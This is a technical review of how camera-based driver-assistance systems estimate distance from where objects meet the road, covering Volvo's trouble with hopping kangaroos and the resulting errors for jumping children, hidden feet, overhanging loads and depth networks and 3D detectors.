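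The tests began in 2015 at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra. Volvo Cars said in a press release that a team of safety experts was filming kangaroos there and studying their roadside behaviour to collect data for a system that would brake automatically. Pedestrian detection was designed for city driving, but the kangaroo system had to work at highway speeds. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer, said kangaroos were smaller and more erratic than the moose, reindeer and cows Volvo had studied in Sweden, but he was confident the company could refine its technology to detect them. The release cited more than 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year in Australia.

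In June 2017, ABC published David Pickett's remark about kangaroos in mid-flight. The work was still under way two years after Volvo first brought its engineers over, according to Car Showroom's *Kangaroos Continue To Confuse Volvo*. Pickett also described a second difficulty in the ABC interview. He said that Volvo first had to identify the animal, and that a kangaroo has a different shape when it is sitting or standing by the road than when it is moving, according to CGTN's *Volvo's self-driving car "confused" by hopping kangaroos*.

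The explanation that the system used the ground as its reference point appears in Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*, Matthews (2017) (a trade-press report on the same interview), and articles by CGTN and Car Showroom. All of them draw on ABC's story, so they don't confirm the explanation independently, and each states it in its own words rather than quoting Pickett. They also differ on which product had the trouble. Matthews names the Large Animal Detection system of the 2017 S90 and XC90, which were on sale, while Just Auto refers to self-driving XC90 prototypes.

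Accounts differ most on the part that radar played:

| Account | What measured the distance |
|---|---|
| Volvo Cars' press release | Not stated. Radar detects moving objects, and the camera helps to work out which way they are moving |
| Just Auto | The road surface is the reference point, but radar and camera work in parallel |
| The Truth About Cars | Radar measures the distance, yet the system uses the ground as a reference point |
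| Gilboy | The place where the animal appears to stand, with no mention of radar |

The last two rows come from The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* and Gilboy's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*. The account in The Truth About Cars is hard to accept as it stands, because radar measures range from its own echo, which doesn't depend on whether the animal is touching the road. If radar alone had supplied the distance, hopping should not have had the reported effect.

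Several explanations could reconcile Pickett's remark with the car having radar. The system might have blended the camera's distance with the radar's. It might have required both sensors to report an object in roughly the same place before braking, and a kangaroo at 20 metres on the radar and 27 in the camera image might have failed that test. Or Pickett might have been describing only the camera's output. Volvo doesn't seem to have published anything that shows which explanation is correct.

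Pickett's description fits the formula, because the error has the right sign, appears during the leap and disappears on landing. Gilboy's version, in which the animal seems to approach and retreat rapidly, matches the range rates in the hop table. Mobile World Live's *Kangaroo hop confounds assisted-driving tech* describes the animals as appearing to move away while they stay at the same distance. The size of the error can't be checked, because none of these accounts gives the height of the hops, the height of the camera or a measured distance. With example heights of 50 centimetres for the kangaroo's feet and 1.4 metres for the camera, the estimate would be 56 per cent too large.

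It is also unclear how much the distance error contributed to Volvo's failure. The unreliable detection that the World Economic Forum reported could have occurred even with perfect distances if the system didn't recognise the animal. Volvo's manuals suggest that recognition was the problem. Volvo Cars' *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, a page of the V90 manual, describes the best case as a large animal with a clear outline that is standing still or walking slowly. It warns that the function can't detect large animals that are moving quickly, or any large animal from the front or behind. Both limits would apply to a kangaroo hopping along the road ahead of the car, however accurately the system could judge its distance. Volvo Cars' *Large animals*, from an XC90 manual, repeats the warning about fast-moving animals and adds that the function is not available in all markets. Neither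 manual mentions an error in distance.

The Truth About Cars reported that in 2017 Pickett believed Volvo would overcome the problem and driverless cars would arrive as planned. According to CGTN, Volvo planned to have self-driving cars on the road by 2021, developed with the safety supplier Autoliv and NVIDIA. Volvo does not seem to have announced a solution since. The EX90, introduced in Australia in 2024, was its first car with lidar, a sensor that needs no contact point. But Smy reported in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that Volvo had dropped lidar for 2026 and ended its contract with the supplier, Luminar. The New Zealand distributor thought its return unlikely, according to MotoringNZ's *EX90's LiDAR-less state set to stay*. Neither article connects Volvo's fitting or removing lidar with kangaroos.

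Two videos from Tesla owners are the other evidence from the road, but neither shows whether leaping affected the distance estimate. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Autopilot Detect a Hopping Kangaroo* (2021) concludes that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, sometimes sees a kangaroo in mid-leap and sometimes doesn't. In one video the car came to a complete stop, but by then the kangaroo had paused in the middle of the road with its feet on the ground. In the other the car didn't stop in time, and the collision damaged a headlight. The collision alone can't show whether the system misjudged the distance, failed to recognise the animal or had too little room to stop.

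### Other objects with their lowest visible point above the road

An object can count as raised without jumping, because the formula depends only on e, and e is greater than zero whenever the lowest point the detector finds is above the road. The heights in this table are illustrative, and every object is actually 20 metres from the example camera.

| Object | Height of the lowest point found | Estimated distance |
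|---|---|---|
| Car whose box ends at the underside of the body instead of the tyres | 0.35 m | 26.7 m |
| Child carried on an adult's hip, with a box of its own | 0.80 m | 46.7 m |
| Child standing behind the bonnet of a parked car | 0.84 m | 50.4 m |
| Tail of a lorry whose wheels the detector misses | 1.00 m | 70 m |
| Load hanging from a crane | 1.20 m | 140 m |
| Traffic light | 5.00 m | none |

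**Hidden feet.** This is probably the commonest kind, since parked cars, walls and hedges line many streets. It also has an odd property. If the top of the obstacle is at height H and distance D, the lowest visible part of the child lies on the ray that just clears it, and the system follows that ray down to the road at

Z' = DC/(C − H)

When a parked car hides a child's feet, the estimated distance to the child depends on the height and distance of the car's bonnet rather than on where the child is standing. If the bonnet is 0.9 metres high and 18 metres away, the estimate is 50.4 metres whether the child is two metres behind it or seven. When the child steps out and the shoes come into view, the estimate falls from about 50 metres to 20 within a few frames.

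Some detectors draw the box down to where the hidden feet ought to be, and the error then depends on how good that guess is. CamLoc also found that location accuracy depends on how well the software locates the feet. *Estimating Distances Between People using a Single Overhead Fisheye Camera* (2023) also shows the effect of hiding the lower body, although it used a ceiling camera and the centre of the bounding box, so the formula above doesn't apply. When something blocked the lower half of a person, the centre of the box shifted outwards from the middle of the image. For one group of pairs, moving the centres down by roughly 10 per cent reduced the average error in the distance between two people from about 50 centimetres to about 23.

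In a production car, hidden feet may prevent detection altogether, so that the driver gets no distance estimate. The V90 manual lists partially obscured pedestrians, cyclists and large animals among the things City Safety cannot detect.

A box that stops at the underside of a car's overhanging body produces about the same error as the child's 35-centimetre jump. The method in the Mobileye patent searches for the shadow under the car to avoid this error.

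Lorries are worse because the body extends well behind the rear wheels. Suppose the tail is 20 metres away, with its lower edge one metre above the road, and the wheels are three metres farther on. The tyres are lower in the image than the tail, so a box that includes them gives 23 metres. That is the correct distance to the wheels, but the car would hit the tail first. The error is three metres at any distance, so it rises from 15 per cent of the distance to the tail at 20 metres to 60 per cent at five. If darkness or shadow hides the tyres and the box ends at the tail, the raised-object formula applies and the estimate is 70 metres.

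The error grows steeply as the lowest point of a hanging object approaches the height of the camera. A load with its lower edge at 1.2 metres appears seven times too far away, and at 1.3 metres it appears 14 times too far away. Timber or pipes that project from the back of a lorry at these heights cause the same error if the detector gives them a separate box. Traffic lights hang far above the camera, so their lowest points are above the horizon row and a system that needs their distance has to get it in some other way. This failure is less dangerous than the error for a load at 1.2 metres, because it is obvious and because cars drive under traffic lights.

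When an adult carries a child, the child's estimated distance depends on whether the detector draws one box around both people or a separate box around each. If the child is on the adult's hip, a single box ends at the adult's shoes and gives the right distance for both. Separate boxes put the adult at 20 metres and the child at 46.7. If the child were on the adult's shoulders, with legs hanging to 1.2 metres above the ground, the child's estimate would be 140 metres. The error does no harm as long as the system also detects the adult, because it will respond to the nearer of the two. But it may not detect the adult. The V90 manual says that City Safety cannot see pedestrians who are carrying larger objects, though it doesn't say whether a child counts as one.

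## What depth networks learn from the ground

The raised-object formula applies to systems whose programmers wrote the ground method into the software. A monocular depth network instead learns from training images to predict a distance for every pixel of a single image. Whether it makes the same error depends on what it learned.

### How developers train a depth network

Training a depth network requires a large collection of road images and a way to score the network's predictions. The most direct way is to have a car record an image and a lidar scan together. A program projects the lidar points into the image, which gives some of the pixels a measured distance, and the network predicts a distance for the same pixels. The program then calculates the loss, a number that grows with the gap between prediction and measurement, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, repeating this for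 many thousands of images.

MonoDepth, a network by Clément Godard and colleagues, learned without measured distances. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency* (2016) describes how it trains on pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras. The network receives one image and predicts how far each pixel shifts between the two. A program uses those shifts to rebuild one image from the other, and the loss measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the real one. In the earlier two-camera example, a child 20 metres away shifted by 15 pixels. If the network predicts ten pixels, which corresponds to 30 metres, the program copies colours from the wrong place and the rebuilt child doesn't match. After training, the network needs only one camera. Other networks learn from successive video frames in much the same way.

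Lidar and stereo pairs both give the right distance for a child in mid-jump. Lidar measures the child directly, and the rays from the two cameras cross at the child whether or not the feet touch the ground. So a network's errors on raised objects don't come from a wrong training signal.

### Why the loss permits a shortcut

The loss depends on the distances the network predicts, not on how it arrives at them. If every object in the training images stands on a flat road and the camera is always at the same height, a network that judges distance from the image row of the contact point will score as well as one that works out the full shape of the scene. Real datasets come close to this. *CHARM3R* (2025), a paper on a system for finding vehicles from cameras at unfamiliar heights, describes KITTI and nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset, as mostly flat-ground.

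The contact point can also be a more accurate cue than object size. At 20 metres, misplacing it by one pixel row causes a far smaller distance error than misjudging a child's height. *GVDepth* (2024) notes that typical object sizes depend heavily on where the images come from, but a camera fixed to a car stays at the same height above the ground.

An error in a jumping child's depth hardly affects the training loss. At 20 metres, a child 1.2 metres tall and 40 centimetres wide covers at most 1,200 pixels, or 0.06 per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. If the network places the child a third too far away and gets everything else right, the average relative error over the image is 0.02 per cent. If the loss weights all pixels equally, a slight improvement in the road's estimated depth would reduce it more than correcting the child's.

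A bicycle study gives a small example of a fitted model that relies mostly on the ground. Padmanaban, Moustafa and Feng (2026), in *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles*, used a rear-facing camera on a bicycle to estimate how much room passing vehicles left the rider, and an ultrasonic sensor measured the true gap for 96 passes. In a simple regression on these data, the row of the bounding box's bottom edge carried 77 per cent of the weight and the box's area 23 per cent. The average error was 13 to 14 centimetres. Always guessing the average gap would have given an error of roughly 27 centimetres if the gaps followed a bell curve, so the box contains useful information.

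Padmanaban and colleagues call the result preliminary. All the data came from one route in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the gaps were 0.88 to 2.41 metres to the side of the bicycle. Judging these gaps is very different from judging a distance of 20 metres ahead. The paper also describes the regression's inputs inconsistently, listing the box's height and shape in one place and its area in another, so the 77 per cent shouldn't be taken as exact. The researchers expect the bottom edge to matter most on flat roads and its relative importance to change where the road slopes sideways.

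### NVIDIA's radar and lidar labels

Cvijetic writes that radar and lidar automatically supply the correct distance for each image used to train NVIDIA's distance network, so NVIDIA can train on as much data as its cars collect without waiting for people to label it. In their patent, Yang and colleagues recommend radar particularly for objects more than 50 metres away. Their method also clamps implausible predictions to safety bounds.

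These labels remove the need to assume flat ground. The flat-ground formula places the earlier pedestrian on the 3 per cent climb at about 25 metres, but the lidar label gives the true distance of 20 metres. A network that behaves like the formula is penalised on every such image, and hills are common enough for these penalties to matter. The network can reduce them by learning to recognise a climb from lane markings, kerbs or other vehicles.

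Automatic labelling would be just as accurate for a jumping child, but cars rarely record one. Ten times as much ordinary driving contains about ten times as many images of jumping children, so they still make up the same tiny share of the average loss. To increase that share, developers would have to look for such images or give them extra weight.

Ordinary driving data includes many people and cars whose lower parts are hidden, so their lowest visible point is above the ground. The lidar label for a child behind a bonnet gives the child's real distance, so training would often penalise a network that always judged distance from the lowest visible point. This may teach the network to treat objects with hidden feet differently. But it can recognise these cases by the visible edge of the bonnet. When a child is in the air, only road is visible below the shoes, so the network may not apply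 what it learned from hidden feet.

Cvijetic doesn't report which cues the trained network uses. The patent focuses on the scale of objects rather than where they meet the road. It warns that a network may learn from scale and then fail with a camera whose images show objects at a different scale, and it proposes a correction.

### Cars pasted into the wrong place

The most direct evidence about these cues is the 2019 study by van Dijk and de Croon, who treated the networks as black boxes, changed the images and recorded how the predicted distances changed. The first version of the paper covered only MonoDepth, and the conference version added three more networks. The four networks were trained on stereo pairs, on video, or on a mixture of measured distances and stereo.

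The main test separated position from size. Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in others, such as an empty lane to the left. They then changed each object to look up to three times as far away as in its original image, in steps of a tenth. In one set of images they changed both position and size, as a real move would. In the others they changed only the position or only the size.

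The table applies this to a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres from the example camera, at a step that should double its distance. The last column gives the behaviour the study found across all the steps.

| Change | Rows below the horizon | Width in the image | Distance from position | Distance from size | Networks' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 35 | 45 pixels | 40 m | 40 m | Close to correct, but too large for one network |
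| Position only | 35 | 90 pixels | 40 m | 20 m | Roughly follow position |
| Size only | 70 | 45 pixels | 20 m | 40 m | No change |

When only an object's position in the image changed, three of the four networks slightly overestimated its distance and one underestimated it. None of them changed their estimates when only its size changed, which is surprising for cars because their widths vary so little. Size still had some influence on MonoDepth, whose estimates varied more when size no longer matched position.

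The position-only images can also be read as showing a car in the air. A car that is still 90 pixels wide but has its tyres only 35 rows below the horizon could be a 3.6-metre-wide car standing on the road 40 metres away, or an ordinary car 20 metres away and 70 centimetres off the ground. Van Dijk and de Croon don't discuss the second reading, but it fits their images exactly, and the networks' estimates came out near the distance that the raised-object formula predicts. At the largest step, the same car would be 93 centimetres above the road.

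The study didn't test a real jump. Its images all came from KITTI, the objects were mostly cars, and the true distance of a pasted object is open to interpretation. In sunshine, a child in the air also casts a separate shadow on the road, which pasting a car higher in the image doesn't reproduce. The results suggest that networks of this generation, at least, would probably make the same error with a jumping child, but they don't show how large the error would be.

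### Only a partial correction for pitch

A network that judges distance from the point where an object meets the road could either find the horizon row in each image or assume that it never moves. MonoDepth partly adjusted for changes in the horizon's position.

Van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to the predicted road surface, extended it to infinite distance to find the network's implied horizon, and compared that with the horizon from lidar. Over 1,892 ordinary KITTI images, the regression slope was 0.60, so when the real horizon moved by ten rows, the network's moved by about six on average. The real horizon varied by only about ten rows either way and the points were widely scattered (correlation 0.50), so the researchers ran a second test. They cropped 194 images at different heights, which moved the horizon by up to 30 rows and imitated a pitch of two to three degrees. The slope was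 then 0.71 and the correlation 0.92. The other three networks also underestimated the shift.

If the same 71 per cent correction applied to obstacles, the half-degree dip that made an obstacle at 60 metres appear to be at 96 would leave only about 2.5 rows of error and an estimate of 67 metres. That may be optimistic, because the crops also changed the estimated distances to obstacles, even though they didn't change how far an obstacle was from the horizon row. Van Dijk and de Croon took this as a sign that the networks judge distance from the obstacle's row in the image itself. Tilting the images sideways by up to ten degrees gave a similar result, with every network detecting the tilt but underestimating it.

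### Objects that disappear into the road

A network that uses the contact point should be able to handle any object standing on the road, even a kind that wasn't in its training data. To test this, van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into KITTI images. MonoDepth detected neither reliably, and its distance map showed flat road where they stood.

The researchers looked for the missing property by changing one at a time. Colour hardly mattered. The average relative error was 12.4 per cent on unmodified images and 13.0 per cent in greyscale, but it rose to 24.4 per cent when they removed texture by filling each object with the average colour of its class. Removing the middle of a car made no real difference either, as the network filled in the shape from the side and bottom edges. Without the bottom edge, the sides of the car became two separate thin objects.

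The bottom edge also had to be dark and thick. In a test across 60 backgrounds, a black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10 per cent of the value for a realistic object, while a white edge failed despite a similar contrast with the road. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, and a network trained on those images can use the shadow to find cars. When van Dijk and de Croon added a shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors.

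MonoDepth also detected two triangles pasted into the images, one with the texture of a car and one plain black, and its distance estimates appeared to follow their lowest points. This result is qualitative and comes from a few images, but it suggests that the network applies the ground-contact assumption even to objects that cannot have appeared in its training data.

A network that depends on a dark lower edge could also miss part of a child in the air, because there may be no dark band beneath the shoes. TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a summary from the two researchers' university, warns that low contrast with the road can make such networks miss objects completely. If the sun is high, however, the child's shadow falls on the road almost directly below, and a network that mistook the shadow for the child's lower edge would get nearly the right distance.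 The shadow experiments used only objects with the shadow attached, so they don't show which of these would happen.

### Whether newer networks still do it

Van Dijk and de Croon did not determine what causes the bias. The training images may have varied too little, or the bias may come from the design of convolutional networks, which process a shape the same way wherever it appears in the image but differently when its size changes. Newer networks differ in both their training images and their design.

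*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, an interactive article, repeats the tests on DPT, a depth network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. DPT still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did. Unlike with MonoDepth, size improved its estimates, but changing size alone still did not make an object look properly farther away. DPT also followed changes in pitch better and detected the fridge even without a shadow. These tests can't separate the effects of DPT's design and its training data, because it had trained on a large mixture of images from different cameras before it trained on KITTI.

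One of its images approximates a raised object by showing only the inner part of a car, without the bottom section. DPT and MonoDepth both placed this partial car about two to four metres farther away than the whole car. The article suggests that the higher contact point could be the reason. The formula predicts an error in this direction, and the network with the broader training made it too.

Nobody seems to have published the pasted-object test for the large general-purpose depth models of 2025 and 2026. Some recent papers can be mistaken for confirmation. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), for example, states that single-image networks judge distance mostly from height in the image, but only in a review of earlier work. Its own experiments use models that combine several photos.

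Tests with tilted cameras provide indirect evidence of whether depth networks rely on image rows. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) trains depth networks to cope with a rolling camera and compares them with existing models, including Depth Anything V2, a widely used general-purpose model. The existing models sometimes did better on level images and on some tests with tilts of up to 15 degrees, but the paper reports no such advantage for tilts of up to 45 degrees. This could be because the existing models rely on image rows or because they have trouble recognising tilted cars.

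Dark edges also mislead newer models. In *Geometric Collapse*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) took edges from an image, rotated and moved them, and drew them back in as dark lines where the scene had no edge. These misplaced edges changed Depth Anything V2's predicted distances about three times as much as noise of the same strength did, and the changes spread beyond the altered pixels. Most of the images showed indoor rooms, and the lines covered about a third of each image, far more than a shadow would. Still, the result suggests that larger training sets haven't taught these models to reject edges that have no physical cause.

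The usual benchmarks would probably not reveal errors on raised objects. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models and found single-image depth close to its ceiling on public test sets, where the best average error had fallen from 5.5 to 4.9 per cent in two years. On the paper's own recordings of streets, stations and museums, errors were three to four times as high. The scoring for those recordings excludes people and vehicles, so a model could misplace every pedestrian without lowering its score. The single-image test also rescales each prediction to fit the true distances before scoring it, which hides errors that affect the whole image.

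Even distances along the road remain difficult to estimate at long range. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) examines images on which current models fail, including three driving scenes with open ground. In one scene, the measured road points were mostly between about 8 and 113 metres away but occupied only a narrow band of image rows. All 11 models got the change in distance across that band wrong. Measurements covered less than 4 per cent of the pixels in these scenes, all of them on the ground, so the results do not cover objects standing on the road or above it.

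### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have been tested more directly. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 of them which of two objects was closer. In some computer-generated scenes, the closer object appeared higher in the image than the farther one, against the usual pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 42.8 per cent on these scenes, compared with 94.4 per cent when position and size agreed with the true distance. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's fell from 98.6 to 7.4 per cent. Misleading position reduced accuracy more than misleading size did in eight of the 11 models.

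The models still encoded the correct order. A simple classifier recovered it from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representation of the two objects in 99 per cent of the scenes with misleading positions. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened that signal inside the model, its accuracy rose from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent. Misleading positions reduced accuracy less in real photographs, from 89.2 to 75 per cent for the same model, because natural conflicts are less extreme.

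Ordinary pictures are an obvious source of the habit. Among pairs of objects at clearly different heights in the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower one was closer 76.3 per cent of the time. More training doesn't reliably remove the habit. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three models on up to two million examples of spatial questions. The gap between usual and unusual arrangements shrank from 34 percentage points to 3 for one model on one benchmark, but widened from 22 to 37 for a different model on another. These models don't output a distance in metres, so the results can't replace tests of depth networks, but they show that scale and varied photographs don't by themselves eliminate a reliance on position.

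### Training for or against the cue

Developers have drawn opposite lessons from the 2019 study. *Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth* (2022) tries to preserve vertical position because the network relies on it. During training, it pastes parts of the correct distance map into the image as strips that run the full height of the image, instead of as small rectangles. *GVDepth* also treats the contact point as valuable prior knowledge for cars.

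*Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) lists "excessive dependence on the vertical image position" among the main risks of overfitting, or learning patterns that hold only in the training data. According to the paper, developers had done little about this because training on stereo pairs requires pixels in the two images to correspond exactly, which limited most methods to simple changes such as flipping the images left to right. Its remedy, data grafting, joins parts of different training images one above the other, making the same cut in both images of a pair so that their pixels still correspond.

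Grafting weakens the link between an image row and a distance, so a network trained this way has less reason to rely on the absolute row. But each piece of street moves as a whole, and the cars in it still touch the road beneath them, so the training does nothing to discourage the assumption that objects touch the ground.

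## How 3D object detectors build in contact with the ground

A monocular depth network predicts a distance for every pixel, but a braking function needs information about whole objects. A 3D detector finds each object in the image and outputs a 3D box with a position, size and heading. The position includes the object's distance, which engineers call depth, and its height relative to the camera. In principle, a 3D detector can therefore report that a child is 20 metres away and 35 centimetres above the road, which the ground formula cannot do. But some detectors use contact with the ground to estimate depth, and others can learn to rely on it.

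### Why depth is the weakest output

Benchmarks compare a detector's boxes with labelled ones. KITTI measures the overlap between two boxes as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if the overlap is at least 70 per cent for a car or 50 per cent for a pedestrian. The score, called average precision, is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, averaged over different levels of recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). A perfect detector scores 100.

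A small depth error is enough to fail this test. If a four-metre car faces directly away from the camera and the predicted box is otherwise correct, a depth error of 71 centimetres brings the overlap below 70 per cent. For a pedestrian whose box is 80 centimetres deep, the limit is 27 centimetres. With the example camera, misplacing the contact point of a car 40 metres away by one pixel row changes the distance estimate by 1.1 metres, which can be enough for the car to count as missed.

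Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, measured how much each of a detector's outputs contributes to its errors. In M3D-RPN, one of the two detectors they tested, nearly all of the error came from depth. It scored 54.3 on cars in KITTI, with a required overlap of 50 per cent. When they kept its depth estimates but replaced its other outputs with the correct values, the score rose only to 55.6. When they kept only its size estimates and corrected everything else, including depth, the score rose to 99.1.

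Qin and Li (2022), in *MonoGround*, give two reasons why depth is hard to estimate from a single image, besides the basic one that a pixel fixes only a direction. First, many detectors represent each object by its centre, and a tall van's centre appears higher in the image than a low car's at the same distance, so the network has to separate height from depth. Second, training gives such a detector only one depth value per object, so an image with two cars provides two values, whereas a lidar scan provides a depth network with thousands.

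### MonoGround: the bottom of the box as ground

Earlier detectors that used the ground assumed a fixed plane, 1.65 metres below the camera on KITTI. MonoGround no longer assumes the ground is flat, but it still assumes that objects lie on it, which Qin and Li say "holds for all common objects like cars, pedestrians, and cyclists". If so, the bottom face of each labelled box lies on the ground, and the labels already contain the shape of the road wherever there is an object.

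During training, a program picks up to 5,500 random points on the bottom face of each box and projects them into the image. Each point then has a place in the image and a known depth. One branch of the network predicts a map of ground depths, and the loss is the difference between this map and the sampled depths. A car now supplies hundreds or thousands of depth values instead of one, without lidar or a second camera.

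The object hides most of the ground beneath it, so the branch uses filters that cover a wider area, including the surrounding road. It also receives each pixel's row and column as extra inputs, which help it learn how distance depends on the row.

To estimate an object's depth, the detector

1. finds the object's centre in the image, and from it the centre and four corners of the box's bottom face;
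2. looks up the ground depth at the bottom centre, and averages the depths at opposite corners, which gives three estimates;
3. calculates three more from the object's predicted height, using the size equation, and takes a seventh directly from the network;
4. averages all seven, giving less weight to those that the network marks as uncertain.

In 2022, MonoGround scored 14.36 for cars at the moderate difficulty level on KITTI's test images, about half a point above the 13.89 scored by MonoFlex, the detector it extends. In a second experiment, on the validation images, the full set of changes raised the score by one point, from 16.37 to 17.37. Adding the ground depths alone lowered it to 15.54. Adding the wider filters as well brought it to 16.67, and the pixel coordinates supplied the rest of the gain.

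MonoGround's labels would still be correct for a jumping child, because the depths are sampled from the bottom face of the child's box, which would also be in the air. But they would contradict almost every other label, because a ground point on the same image row is normally farther away. If the network has learned the usual relationship, its three ground depths for the child 20 metres away and 35 centimetres up would each be 26.7 metres. If the other four estimates were correct and all seven had equal weight, the average would be 22.9 metres. Qin and Li did not test such a case, and the real weights could make the error larger or smaller.

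### Ground Plane Matters: contact points and a horizon

*Ground Plane Matters* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why most detectors had neglected the ground. Earlier methods projected the corners or centre of the box's bottom face, but nothing visible marks those points in the image, so networks locate them poorly. These methods also used a fixed ground plane, which is wrong whenever the car pitches or rolls. The paper's detector, GPENet, is designed to fix both problems.

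GPENet predicts four contact points for a car, one per wheel, and two for a pedestrian or cyclist. KITTI has no labels for such points, so a program derives them from the labelled boxes. For cars, it assumes that the front and rear wheels are 70 per cent of the box's length apart and that the left and right wheels are 90 per cent of its width apart. It places every point on the bottom face of the box, whether or not that face is on the road.

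To find the horizon, the network marks the pixels that probably belong to it, and a program fits a line to them. Buildings often hide the horizon, so the program also looks for nearly vertical edges, such as lamp posts and the corners of buildings. If it finds more than three whose directions agree closely, it sets the horizon at right angles to them. This corrects the line's slope, and so the estimate of the car's roll, but the line's height in the image, which depends on pitch, still comes from the network. To make the training labels for the horizon, another program fits a plane through the bottom centres of all the labelled boxes in the scene.

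GPENet gets the tilt of the road plane from the estimated horizon, and the plane's distance below the camera from the known camera height, 1.65 metres. It then finds where the ray through each wheel's contact point meets the plane. This applies the formula Z = fC/y, with y measured from the estimated horizon instead of a fixed row. The average depth of the four contact points gives the car's depth, and their relative positions give its length, width and heading. A final network corrects the depth, size and heading.

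GPENet scored 15.44 for moderate-difficulty cars on the KITTI test, about a point above MonoGround but only 0.05 above the next best detector in the comparison. In experiments on the validation images, projecting onto a fixed plane was only marginally better than predicting the box directly, and estimating the horizon added another 1.26 points. With the estimated plane, using the wheels' contact points instead of the corners of the box raised the score from 8.70 to 17.35. So in 2022 the ground helped much only if the system knew both the contact points and the plane accurately.

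All of this improves how the system uses the contact point, so it doesn't help with an object that has none. GPENet also calculates an object's height from its depth, so it would overestimate both for a raised object. Before the final corrections, it would place the jumping child 26.7 metres away and estimate the child's height as 1.6 metres instead of 1.2. The correction network could reduce these errors only if it had learned to, and it was trained on the same ordinary street scenes.

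### Predicting depth directly

Later detectors mostly stopped calculating depth from the ground. According to *CHARM3R*, most single-camera detectors now predict depth by regression, meaning the network outputs it directly. The paper's results on simulated images show why, as its detector scored 26.6 with ground depth alone, whereas a standard detector, GUP Net, scored 53.8.

A network that uses regression can still learn to use the image row, as van Dijk and de Croon found for depth networks. *CHARM3R* provides some evidence by testing detectors on simulated images from cameras 70 centimetres lower and 76 centimetres higher than the one used in training. The table gives the scores for cars at 70 per cent overlap.

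| Detector | Lower camera | Training height | Higher camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| Ground depth alone | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 |
| CHARM3R | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| GUP Net trained at each height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

The last row shows that the images from the new heights contained enough information. GUP Net failed because the relationships it had learned held only for the old height.

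Lowering the camera by 70 centimetres moves an object up the image by as many rows as lifting the object 70 centimetres would. If GUP Net judged distance only from the row, and the simulated camera was about 1.5 metres up, as on the nuScenes cars, it would have placed objects almost twice as far away as they were. On average, it placed them only 0.53 metres too far away, so it must have used other cues, most likely size, since it calculates depth partly from an object's height. The average may understate the errors, because positive and negative ones cancel. Unlike a jump, lowering the camera also moves the road in the image, so a detector could have used the road's new position to correct its distance estimates.

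The CHARM3R detector averages the predicted depth with a ground depth calculated from the new camera height. When the camera height changes, the two depths are wrong in opposite directions, so their errors largely cancel. But averaging can make a detector less robust to raised objects, such as a jumping child. If the predicted depth for the child were correct at 20 metres and the ground depth were 26.7 metres, the average would be 23.3 metres.

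Results on real data were much poorer. A GUP Net trained on nuScenes scored 18.4 for cars on nuScenes, at 50 per cent overlap, but 0.02 on CODa, which was recorded by a campus robot with its camera 75 centimetres above the ground. CHARM3R raised the CODa score only to 0.30. The two datasets differ in much more than camera height, so the test can't isolate the effect of height. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), a longer work that includes CHARM3R, acknowledges that unfamiliar camera heights remain a problem.

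Lian and colleagues ran the test closest to a raised object, a version of van Dijk and de Croon's pasted-car test on 3D detectors. The estimated depth changed when only an object's position changed, and especially when only its size changed. The earlier depth networks had ignored changes in size alone. This is encouraging for objects in the air, because jumping doesn't change an object's size in the image. The evidence is weaker for children than for cars, because children vary more in height. The detectors are also now old.

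As part of their proposed remedy, Lian and colleagues paste cars into training images and discard any whose position and size don't match a car standing on flat ground. The extra images therefore strengthen the link between size and position, which doesn't hold when a child jumps.

Nobody seems to have published a test of 3D detectors on jumping pedestrians, or on any real object at a controlled height above the road, so the size of the error for current detectors is unknown.

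### Height in bird's-eye-view systems

Many systems combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Planning software can use this map easily because a car moves along the road, not up or down. To build the map, the system has to assign pixels to cells, and how it does so can depend on an assumption about the ground.

One way to build in contact with the ground is to fix a height for each cell in advance. If the system assumes that the contents of a cell 20 metres ahead are at road level, it takes the image features from 70 rows below the horizon. When a child there jumps 35 centimetres, that row shows only the road beneath the shoes. The shoes appear 52.5 rows below the horizon, which corresponds to the cell 26.7 metres ahead. Sampling at several heights reduces this problem, because a point one metre above the road in the 20-metre cell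 falls on the child's body whether the child is standing or jumping.

*HeightFormer* (2023) describes a system that predicts a height for each cell. The predictions were within 20 centimetres of the true height for 75 per cent of nearby cells, and within 50 centimetres for 75 per cent of distant ones. They are used to find objects in the image, and are accurate enough to find most of them, but not to tell a child making a 35-centimetre jump from one standing still.

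Other systems predict a height for each part of the image and calculate its distance from that. *BEVHeight* (2023) developed this approach for roadside cameras. For a point at height e, the distance is

Z = f(C − e)/y

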